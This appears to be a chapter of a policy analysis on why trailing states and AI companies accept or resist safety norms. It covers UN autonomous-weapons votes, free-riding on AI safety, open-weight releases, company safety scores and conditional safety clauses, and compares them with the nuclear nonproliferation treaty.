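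### Votes and talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2023 the UN General Assembly has voted every year on a resolution about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The first resolution passed by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, and the second by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). The third, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), passed by 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions. In October 2026, 163 states voted for the next one in committee, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots.

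None of the first three resolutions banned anything or opened treaty negotiations, so these majorities don't necessarily show support for either step. In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the Stop Killer Robots coalition itself described the 2025 text as "a modest approach".

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is the forum for negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its members have discussed the subject in Geneva since 2014 and decide by consensus. By September 2026, 130 states had expressed general support for a binding instrument, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seventy-six states were ready to negotiate from the existing draft, and 70 of them belonged to the convention, a majority of its 128 parties.

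The majority wanted to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented agreement on a mandate at a review conference that ended on 21 November 2026, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Delegates instead told an expert group to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and postponed the decision on whether it would be legally binding. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker result to Russia in particular.

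Supporters and opponents do differ in military capability. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and none of them is a leading military AI power. Human Rights Watch names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as having repeatedly blocked negotiations. Of the 26 countries that spoke most often at the March 2026 session, Automated Decision Research found that 13 (50%) supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position. Among all states, roughly two-thirds supported one. Speaking often is only a rough sign of having something at stake, since Cuba and Panama were also among the 26.

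A vote on AI in nuclear command systems gives a cleaner comparison, because it is fairly clear which states have nuclear weapons. In December 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution on such systems by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. RSIS found that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, so all 118 votes in favour came from states with no nuclear command system to regulate. Similarly, no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The resolution's supporters may well be sincere, but their votes do not show whether they would accept the same limits if they had nuclear weapons.

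The pattern is less consistent for autonomous weapons. The table compares Human Rights Watch's report of the 2024 vote in the full Assembly with the UN record of the 2025 committee vote and the Spanish ministry's list.

| State | 2024 resolution | 2025 resolution | REAIM 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | For | Against | Not endorsed |
| Russia | Against | Against | Not endorsed |
| Israel | Abstained | Against | Not endorsed |
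| China | Abstained | Abstained | Not endorsed |
| India | Abstained | For | Not endorsed |
| Türkiye | Abstained | Abstained | Endorsed |
| Ukraine | Abstained | No vote recorded | Endorsed |
| South Korea | For | For | Endorsed |
| Pakistan | For | For | Endorsed |

South Korea has a large and advanced arms industry and voted for both resolutions. Belarus, which is not a leader in military AI, voted against both, as did its ally Russia. Alliances and domestic politics, as well as capability, influence these votes.

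### Pakistan, Türkiye and India

If a state has nothing to lose from a ban only while it is weak, its support for the ban should fade as its own industry grows. Pakistan, Türkiye and India have all built up drone industries, so they are good cases for testing this.

Pakistan called for a ban as early as 2013, two years before it first used a home-built armed drone in combat. It has kept that position, and in the 2025 committee vote it supported the resolution as a whole and each of the eleven paragraphs on which states voted separately. Of the three, Pakistan offers the best evidence that a state's commitment can last after it becomes more capable. But Pakistan may also support a ban because its main adversary, India, is richer and can afford more of any new weapon. A ban that bound both would therefore suit Pakistan even with a drone industry of its own. And because India is one of the countries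 blocking a treaty, Pakistan has not yet had to give anything up.

Türkiye abstained in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and may have done so to protect its drone exports. But Turkish companies were already selling armed drones widely before the first resolution. With no votes from before the industry grew, it is impossible to tell from the votes whether that growth changed the government's position.

India moved in the opposite direction from the prediction. The United Nations recorded it voting against the resolution in committee in 2023. India then abstained in 2024 and voted in favour in 2025. The most likely reason is that the resolution changed. The 2024 text set up consultations in New York, where no single state has a veto. The 2025 text only encouraged further exchanges and referred the work back to Geneva, where India can block any result. India still abstained on the paragraph about future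 negotiations. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania also abstained in 2024 and voted in favour in committee in 2025. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect this, since a shallower text attracts more support.

Support did not visibly fall in any of the three countries as the drone industry grew. Three votes on three different texts are weak evidence, and I give them some weight only because there is almost no other evidence.

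Three votes are too few to settle the question, and a state can have a drone industry without having a capability for autonomous weapons. A proper test would require a binding rule that states can follow or break, and none exists yet.

### Norms as a way to tie down the leader

Some critics argue that laggards promote restrictive norms to hold the leaders back. They are right that a state that is behind can gain from the leader's restraint even if it does not care about the danger the norm is meant to reduce. One precedent is Russia, which was struggling to afford new field guns to match Austria-Hungary's when it proposed the Hague Peace Conference of 1899.

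Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, apply this argument to China. They argue that its government favours arms control for AI for two reasons. First, it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts and agencies will enforce a treaty while the Communist Party makes sure that Chinese developers ignore it. Second, it knows that it is behind in foundation models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up. They think inspectors could do little about the cheating, because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with no change that an inspector could see.

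A laggard may want a treaty because it is behind or because it plans to cheat, and Fudenberg and Koh's profit formula shows how much each motive could be worth. Suppose again that α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, and that over some period the leader would advance five steps and the laggard three. If both race, the laggard's profit falls to about 0.9 of its starting level, because 0.3 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.1. If both stop, it stays at 1. If the leader stops and the laggard secretly carries on, it rises to about 2.5. This laggard would therefore gain a little from a treaty that both sides keep, and much more from one it can break. Good verification would remove the chance to cheat, but the laggard would still have the smaller reason to want a treaty.

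To support the charge of cheating, Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, the poor Soviet record on arms control and China's conduct under trade agreements. These cases show that governments cheat when they expect to get away with it, but they are weaker evidence of what China intends with AI. Dodge and Hochberg also predict that China will join an agreement only if its leaders expect a comparative advantage. This prediction is hard to test because almost any decision to join would seem to confirm it.

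China's conduct on military AI does not look like an attempt to trap a law-abiding rival. A government with that plan could have voted for every resolution and endorsed every declaration without constraining itself, since it meant to ignore them. China instead abstained on autonomous weapons in 2024 and 2025 and declined to endorse the last two REAIM declarations. Dodge and Hochberg could fairly answer that their argument concerns frontier models and chips, where China trails, and that China has a strong drone industry to protect. China's enthusiasm for general AI governance and its caution about weapons would then fit their point that trailing states promote restrictive norms, but would still not show that China intends to cheat. Trailing states are also not alone in choosing norms by advantage, since Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China chips, software and talent as broadly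 as possible, which is an access norm that favours the leader.

### The reasons weaker states give, and how to test them

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons give other reasons. The 2024 resolution mentions an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of these weapons to armed groups. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) adds legal, ethical and accountability concerns. It also points to growing reports that such weapons are already on the battlefield. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has no army that would benefit, wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

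Some of these reasons are self-interested but do not involve a plan to overtake anyone. A country with no autonomous weapons is more likely to be attacked with them than to use them, so it benefits if fewer exist. It cannot use a leader's pause to catch up, because it has no programme of its own. Only a close rival could have the motive that Dodge and Hochberg describe, and few of the 130 supporters are close rivals of the United States. Belgium, one of the leading supporters, is a NATO member that depends on American protection. Weakening the American armed forces would make Belgium less safe, so its support is hard to explain as an effort to constrain the United States.

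A government's attitude to inspections can help to distinguish these motives, since one that plans to cheat should resist them and one that fears being cheated should ask for them. But inspections can also expose military weaknesses, as Lamberth and Scharre note, so an honest but secretive government may refuse them too. Another sign is whether a state would give something up, either by banning the cheap drones it makes itself along with the expensive systems only its rivals can afford, or by limiting its own weapons before any treaty requires it to.

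A treaty that the leaders ignore would offer little to a state that mainly wants to restrain them, but it could still offer a good deal to one that wants to stigmatise the weapon or agree limits with neighbours of similar strength. Under the convention's rules, a majority of 65 parties can call a negotiating conference without consensus, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Seventy parties have said they are ready to negotiate from the existing draft, but many of them did so on the condition that the talks stay inside the convention, and in November they accepted two more years of discussion. Caution about a treaty without the main producers is also reasonable on humanitarian grounds, so this delay doesn't show that they mainly want to restrain the leaders. If the talks fail in 2028, the number of states willing to go ahead without the leaders will be better evidence of their motives than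 any vote so far.

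## Free-riding on the restraint of others

A government that cannot train a frontier model becomes safer when the leaders in AI hold back, even if it promises nothing itself, because avoiding a global catastrophe benefits every country. Economists call this a public good because one country can enjoy it without leaving less for others, and nobody can exclude a country that did not help. National governments can tax people to pay for public goods, but no world government can tax states, so each state has a reason to let others provide them.

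How much harm this free-riding does depends on how separate efforts combine. The economist Scott Barrett described three ways they can combine in a chapter of *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), by the International Task Force on Global Public Goods. In *Why Cooperate?*, he later gave each one a chapter.

### Best effort, total effort and weakest link

A best-effort good is as large as the biggest single contribution. American researchers developed both of the main polio vaccines for American patients, and the rest of the world then used them. A total-effort good is the sum of all contributions. Cuts in greenhouse gases, for example, help equally wherever they happen. A weakest-link good is only as large as the smallest contribution. One country that fails to eliminate a disease can undo a campaign to eradicate it.

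Suppose three developers put 10, 8 and 2 units of effort into safety, and the smallest contributor then stops.

| Kind of good | AI example | Safety with all three | Safety after the laggard stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best effort | Published alignment research | 10 | 10 |
| Total effort | Spending on safety | 20 | 18 |
| Weakest link | Keeping a dangerous model's weights private | 2 | 0 |

Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems do what their developers intend. If a leader publishes a method that works, a laggard can copy it without paying for the failed attempts, and the leader loses no safety. This free-riding is harmless, and leaders should want more of it. But the laggard still has to spend money on applying the method, and the method may not suit its models, because leaders study the problems of their own models first. A similar problem arises with vaccines. Barrett's chapter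 for the task force cites an estimate that only 10% of research funds went to the diseases responsible for 90% of the burden on the world's poorest people.

When safety depends on total spending, a laggard's free-riding does some damage, roughly in proportion to the laggard's size. If three leaders each spend 100 on safety and ten laggards each spend 5, the total is 350, and it falls by a seventh if every laggard stops. The indirect effects may be larger. Barrett explains that when some countries cut pollution, their industries' costs rise and production moves to countries that have not cut theirs. A developer that tests its models for months could similarly lose customers to one that skips the tests. After running their strategy games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that companies and states would probably never contribute equally to safety, but that coordinating their research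 was still critical.

The release of a dangerous open-weight model is a weakest-link problem. Suppose five developers can each train a model that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Four keep their weights private and block dangerous requests, but the fifth publishes its weights. Anyone can now download that model and train it further to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The other four developers' precautions still protect against misuse of their own models, but a determined attacker can use the published one instead.

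When the leaders lock up their best systems, the most dangerous system an attacker can obtain may well be a laggard's. Models of AI races can miss this risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower adds no risk while it is behind, because danger depends only on the most capable system.

Barrett's account of disease eradication helps show how hard it is to prevent free-riding. If the last country with a disease gains by eliminating it once everyone else has, countries need only coordinate, though rich ones may have to help poor ones with the cost. Smallpox was roughly like this. Eradicating it took about $100 million in outside money and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year, although voluntary contributions were meager and the campaign nearly failed. If the last country would rather keep the disease than pay to eliminate it, it faces a prisoner's dilemma, and the others must find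 a way to change its incentives. A company that earns its money from open models is closer to the prisoner's dilemma, since it gains from releasing a model whether or not anyone else refrains.

### Why laggards give their models away

A company without the best model cannot charge what the leader charges. It has no lead to protect, so it gives up little by publishing its model's weights. Doing so can attract users and outside programmers who would otherwise have ignored the company, and can push down the leader's prices, which fund its research.

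Releasing a model's weights is especially attractive to a company that earns its money elsewhere. A cloud provider, for example, can sell the computing power people use to run a free model. Explaining why Meta released its models, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that selling access to them was not the company's business. If a leader earns 100 from selling access and a laggard earns 5, publishing the weights might cost the leader 80 and the laggard 4. An extra 10 in cloud or advertising revenue would then justify release for the laggard but not for the leader.

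Most such releases are harmless, and many are useful. A release becomes a weakest-link problem only when the model has a capability that the leaders have good reason to withhold.

### Why the danger grows with time

More developers can produce a given capability as its cost falls. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, training a model to a level that costs $100 million today would cost $12.5 million in two years and about $1.6 million in four, even if chips became no cheaper. The estimate rests on older models and simple tests of text prediction, so the current rate could be quite different.

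The cost of using a model has fallen faster than the cost of training one. Cottier and colleagues found in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) that the price of using a model of a given ability fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. A developer has to pay for training, but someone who downloads a finished model pays only for use. As training gets cheaper, more companies could therefore release a dangerous model, and cheaper use means more people could do harm with it.

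A larger number of capable developers also makes it more likely that one of them will be careless. If each has a 5% chance of releasing a dangerous model, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 14% with three developers and 64% with twenty. A norm that three companies could keep by informal agreement might be unworkable a few years later, when there are many more developers.

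Time also helps defenders, though. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them, sometimes for under $50 a run, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Barry estimates for Epoch AI that open models trail by six to seven months on cybersecurity. That would put a comparable open model at around October or November, although an average lag is a poor guide to one exceptional model. A six-month restriction is worth having if software companies use the time to fix the flaws, but it achieves much less if they don't, or if no patch can remove the danger.

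### Which companies signed, and which kept their word

There is more evidence about trailing companies than about trailing states, because the companies have faced at least three sets of safety norms since 2024. One is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories agreed, among other things, to publish a safety framework explaining how they will assess and manage severe risks. Twenty companies have signed, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which ranks the commitments among the lightest of the nine sets of rules it compares.

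The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for such models, which began to apply in August 2025. A company that declines to sign must still obey the Act and show compliance in some other way.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text asks the companies for four layers of checks, including outside evaluations and independent board-level oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). President Trump called it "morally binding". The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and too new to have a record of compliance.

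The table combines these norms with the Future of Life Institute's scores from July 2026. The Seoul column shows whether each company signed and, if so, whether it had published the promised framework.

| Company | Country | Safety score | Seoul commitments | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | Signed, published | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | Signed, published | Signed | Signed |
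| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | Signed, published | Signed | Signed by Google |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | Signed, published | Declined | Signed |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | Signed, not published | No public stance | Not a signatory |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | Not signed | No public stance | Not a signatory |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | Signed, published | Safety chapter only | Signed |
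| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | Not signed | No public stance | Not a signatory |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | Signed, not published | Signed | Not a signatory |

The three leading companies signed all the commitments and published their frameworks. Of the six trailing companies, four signed the Seoul commitments, but only Meta and xAI published a framework. The other two, Mistral and Z.ai, did not, even though the commitments would have been a small burden to keep and publishing a framework was their most visible part. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the Seoul commitments, but they and Z.ai joined a domestic set of commitments in China.

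Publishing a framework also requires little of a company. According to the institute, Anthropic and Meta have mostly implemented theirs, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are still implementing theirs. The institute based Anthropic's rating on the company's own answers to a survey.

Meta's refusal to sign the EU code was the clearest open rejection. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but objected that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that its copyright terms overreached, so its partial signature is not evidence that it found the safety rules too strict. Both companies later signed the White House accord, which commits them to less, is not backed by law, and involved a president directly. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument about shallow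 agreements would predict this.

### Scores for safety practice

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, based its scores on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then across areas, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

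No company did well. Anthropic scored 2.66, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades differed most in risk assessment, where the three leaders each earned a C+ and four of the six trailing companies got an F. The leaders earned only a D+ or a D for preparing for AI that could match or exceed human abilities, and every trailing company got an F. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) had already reported that top performers were widening the gap in the previous edition.

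The Future of Life Institute's safety scores measure openness as much as safety. The institute concedes that it often cannot distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice. The four companies with the lowest scores, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not answer its survey. Answering the survey is one of the indicators, and so is endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could lose credit for disagreeing with that policy, however carefully it tested its models.

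Of the nine companies' chief executives, only Zhang Peng of Z.ai endorsed the statement. A ban on superintelligence would stop Z.ai's stronger rivals first, so he had less to lose by signing than their chief executives did. He may still believe what the statement says. Publishing the safety framework that Z.ai promised in Seoul would have been a better test of his commitment, because it would have burdened only Z.ai.

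### Clauses that let leaders copy the laggard

Some leading developers have safety rules that depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

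Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Its earlier policy committed it to pause unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough. The current version only commits it to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do. The board and an independent trust must approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on the argument that rivals already pose a greater risk. The institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind had in effect dropped its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had weakened its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

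The reasoning behind these clauses has some merit. If anyone can download a model that explains how to attack a power station, blocking the same answer in a paid product inconveniences honest engineers and hardly slows an attacker. But the small risks added by each leader accumulate. Suppose a laggard's release raises the yearly risk of a disaster by two percentage points, and five leaders then relax their safeguards, each adding another 0.3. Each leader can truthfully call its own contribution minor, but together they add 1.5 points, bringing the total increase to 3.5.

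The clauses also give a laggard's carelessness more influence than it would have if leaders' rules were unconditional. A leader may lower its safeguards in response to a smaller company's release, so one release can weaken protection in products with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's requirement to stay more careful than its rival limits how far it can lower its safeguards but still lets it lower them. OpenAI's framework also leaves OpenAI to decide whether two models are comparable, and much depends on that judgment.

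The leaders attached similar conditions to pacing. By July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed having the option to slow or pause, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said he would support a pause. Each offer depended on several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. None of the three companies promised to go first. When Amodei made his more modest proposal in September, Hassabis joined Altman and Musk in supporting it.

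In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader may slow down while its follower races, because the leader's own restraint reduces the risk. A leader that will stop only if everyone stops has chosen to make the pause a weakest-link good, which any well-resourced follower can prevent by refusing to stop.

Musk's support also shows that a public endorsement reveals little about a company. The institute's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and they found no procedure linking its risk thresholds to release decisions. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' games, companies similarly stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally.

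### The case against the rules

Trailing companies and their investors make a serious argument that safety rules protect incumbents. Marc Andreessen, an investor who was then on Meta's board, wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that some chief executives wanted regulation because it would shield a cartel of approved companies from start-ups and open-source rivals. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics revived this charge against pacing in September 2026.

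Part of the argument is that fixed compliance costs take a larger share of revenue from smaller companies. If compliance costs every developer $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 10% for one earning $200 million. The argument also concerns who writes the rules. CSIS found that the American state laws that passed were modest and mirrored what industry already does, while the heaviest proposals failed. Leaders need to change little to comply with a rule modelled on their own habits, but a follower may have to build a department. A pause that binds everyone equally also keeps the leader in front for as long as it lasts.

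Defenders of open weights point out that universities and small firms can adapt an open model without asking permission, and that a government can run one on its own computers without depending on a foreign supplier that might cut it off. Outside researchers can also examine the weights for flaws that the developer missed or did not disclose. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that this scrutiny makes open models safer, and that it is dangerous to concentrate power over AI in a few companies.

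The complaint about costs is strongest against a rule that covers everyone, and most existing rules don't. CSIS found that American state bills usually apply only above high thresholds for training compute, often combined with thresholds for spending or revenue. Anthropic's proposal for legislators covers only the largest systems and developers. Such rules exempt start-ups while they are small. The trailing companies they do cover are large ones such as Meta, which can afford a compliance department. The complaint is stronger in Europe, where the EU's thresholds are lower and regulators can also designate smaller models.

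Followers have also won some of these disputes. S.B. 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down dangerous models and, in some cases, modified copies of them. Developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers, so the rule was particularly threatening to those who release open-weight models. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York.

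Pacing protects incumbents if it limits every developer's rate of progress, because the ranking then stays the same. If it holds back only developers above a safety threshold, followers can catch up, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Followers therefore have good reason to demand such a threshold, but this demand is not an objection to pacing itself.

Scrutiny is a benefit of open weights, but publishing weights does not oblige a company to explain how it tested the model. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral, all known for open models, scored between D and D- for sharing information, while the three leaders, which sell access to closed models, scored between B+ and B-. The comparison is a little unfair because the institute's indicators give no credit for releasing weights. It still suggests that companies decide separately whether to release a model openly and whether to be open about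 its risks.

Scrutiny can't help much if researchers find the flaw after thousands of people have downloaded the model. Zuckerberg himself became more guarded in July 2025, writing that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. The remaining disagreement is fairly narrow, because nearly all the benefits of open weights come from models that pose no catastrophic danger, and a norm could restrict only the few that do. It is hard to agree on a threshold for restriction before someone releases a model that crosses it, particularly when the developers who want a high threshold have the most to gain from it.

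### Does being behind explain weak safety practice?

The three leaders average 2.32 on the institute's scores and the six trailing companies average 0.75, so a company's position and its practice are clearly correlated. But this is a rough test, because the leaders are also all American and all sell access to closed models, and either fact might explain the difference.

A company's country explains less of its score than whether it leads or trails. The leading American companies scored 2.32, against 0.99 for Meta and xAI, a gap of 1.33 points under the same federal government. Among the trailing companies, the three Chinese ones scored 0.74, only 0.25 below the Americans. Mistral scored lowest of all, although it is based in the region with the most demanding AI law. Country may still matter for particular norms, since both trailing American companies published a safety framework and none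 of the trailing foreign ones did. California's disclosure law cannot be the whole reason, because xAI's framework dates from August 2025, a month before the governor signed the law.

Business model does not separate the companies cleanly either. The four developers best known for open weights average 0.64, and xAI, whose main products are closed, scored 0.65. Size explains the scores even less well. Meta, one of the largest companies in the world, scored half as high as Anthropic, and Alibaba scored almost the same as the much smaller Z.ai.

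Position is therefore the best single predictor of the four, but a sample of nine companies is far too small to prove anything. It is also unclear what causes what, because leaders have more money for testing, face more attention from regulators and customers, and build the models that most need tests. A company whose model cannot yet design a weapon has less reason to check whether it can, so some of the followers' failing grades are for lacking precautions that were not yet urgent.

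Changes over time further weaken the case that a company's position in the race explains its conduct. In the roughly seven months between the winter and summer editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, although both are large American companies trailing the same three leaders. Meta published a fuller framework and reported more tests, while xAI failed to return the institute's survey for the first time and drew criticism because its chatbot had generated sexual images of children. Falling behind may make carelessness more tempting, but managers at both companies still had a choice.

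## The nonproliferation bargain and what it bought

Leaders can also offer laggards benefits in return for accepting a norm. The largest attempt so far is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised never to get them, in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of talks on disarmament. The NPT is an access norm that offers benefits to the states it restricts, and it has been in force long enough to show some of what those benefits achieved.

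### What each side promised

UNODA's official text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built a bomb since.

| Article | Who is bound | Promise |
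|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | Not to hand over nuclear weapons or help others to make them |
| II | All other members | Not to make or acquire nuclear weapons |
| III | All other members | To let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their nuclear material |
| IV | Everyone | To respect a right to civilian nuclear technology, and to share it where able |
| VI | Everyone | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament |

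The non-nuclear states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and inspectors can check whether their uranium is where it should be. Part of what they got in return was Article VI's promise of good-faith negotiations on disarmament, which is hard to measure and has no deadline. They cannot easily change the terms, because every nuclear-weapon state must approve an amendment, but they can leave on three months' notice if they decide that "extraordinary events" have put their supreme interests in danger.

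A state that promises not to build nuclear weapons also benefits when its neighbours make the same promise, though summaries of the bargain often leave this out. A state that fears a regional rival more than a superpower may value this above reactors or disarmament talks. In the earlier comparison of benefits and drawbacks, it counts as restraint on a rival, and it requires no payment from the leading states.

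### Why most states accepted

The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), a figure that still includes North Korea. Scholars disagree about why so many joined. *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* sorts their explanations into five groups: national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits that depend on the treaty, and domestic politics.

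One explanation is that states without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) argues that nobody could force these states to do so, so the rules had to serve their core interests. But only about thirty countries run nuclear power stations, and access to reactors can hardly have persuaded the rest. For decades, countries could also buy reactors without joining the treaty. Article III lets members sell to non-members as long as inspectors can track the nuclear material involved, and the main suppliers only began to insist on inspecting all of a customer's nuclear material in 1992. Training and medical isotopes were useful to poorer members, but probably not enough to decide a matter of national defence.

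Protection by a superpower explains some of the hardest cases. West Germany, Japan and South Korea could have built nuclear weapons and had enemies nearby, so they gave something up by complying. The Carnegie Endowment points out that such states could do without a bomb if they were certain their patron would defend them. The historian Hal Brands, writing in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), wonders how much of their restraint came from that promise and how much from the American troops stationed in their countries. Sweden and Switzerland, which had both studied building a bomb, joined the treaty without any formal guarantee.

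Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the regime relied on both the bargain and coercion. If either superpower alone had punished an ally for seeking a bomb, the ally might have turned to the other. The superpowers therefore worked together, which shared the burden and kept either from exploiting the other's efforts. Even together, they could coerce only a few states. On this account, the treaty's benefits win over the states that need little persuading, leaving few enough holdouts for the superpowers to coerce.

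Coe and Vaynman tested the theory by examining the treaty's negotiation and collecting data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. Both the negotiation history and the data supported it. Critics are readier to accept that the superpowers colluded than to accept the theory's explanation of why. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in the same forum, gives more weight to Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany and to the rough equality in arsenals that pushed both superpowers to settle their disputes in Europe. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, emphasizes supply, arguing that the superpowers stopped competing sellers from opening a route to the bomb.

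The United States did not enforce nonproliferation consistently. It opposed Pakistan's weapons programme, but once Soviet troops were in Afghanistan, it had more pressing business with Pakistan. In the forum, Brands quotes Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, on that opposition: "we will now set that aside for the time being".

The least flattering explanation is that most members gave up nothing by complying. Slightly more than thirty states have explored building nuclear weapons, and nine have them now. That leaves roughly 160 members that kept their promise without visible effort. *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* argues, however, that renouncing the bomb is a sacrifice for every state, since no government can foresee its security needs decades ahead. This is a fair point, but the sacrifice must be small for a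 country with no reactor and no dangerous neighbour, and the withdrawal clause makes it smaller.

Different explanations seem to fit different members. Most were indifferent to nuclear weapons, most of the rich allies had protection, and a handful, such as Taiwan and South Korea, faced pressure from the superpowers. The United States stopped weapons work in both countries in the 1970s. The formal bargain therefore mattered most as a reason to join for governments that were already inclined to.

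### Whether membership changed behaviour

Statistical studies of the treaty face the selection problem that von Stein raised. Of the 13 studies covered in CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six associated membership with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The cases are few and secret, so reclassifying one or two programmes can change a result.

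*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, is the most careful attempt to measure the effect of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. They treated each country in each year as a separate observation, estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, and matched members with non-members that were similar on that estimate and on other measures. In the matched sample, the estimated probability that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it.

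The treaty can restrain a government that joined reluctantly, or later leaders who regret joining but fear the alarm that leaving would cause. But a reluctant joiner has strong reason to look like a state that never wanted the bomb, as CSIS points out, so differences in what governments privately wanted could still explain part of the gap.

Suppose, for illustration, that only states that want the bomb ever pursue it, and that a tenth of those do so in any year. If the treaty had no effect, producing Fuhrmann and Lupu's figures would require about two-thirds of non-members to want the bomb, but only 11% of members that otherwise looked similar. A hidden gap that wide is possible but not very likely. Fuhrmann and Lupu's sensitivity tests also suggest that only a large hidden bias could reverse the finding. The treaty probably did reduce proliferation, but nobody can say with confidence by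 how much.

### When the payment helped the conduct it was meant to prevent

Civilian nuclear technology is an awkward reward for giving up nuclear weapons. A research reactor that makes isotopes for hospitals also produces plutonium. An enrichment plant that makes fuel for a power station can make material for a bomb, given more time.

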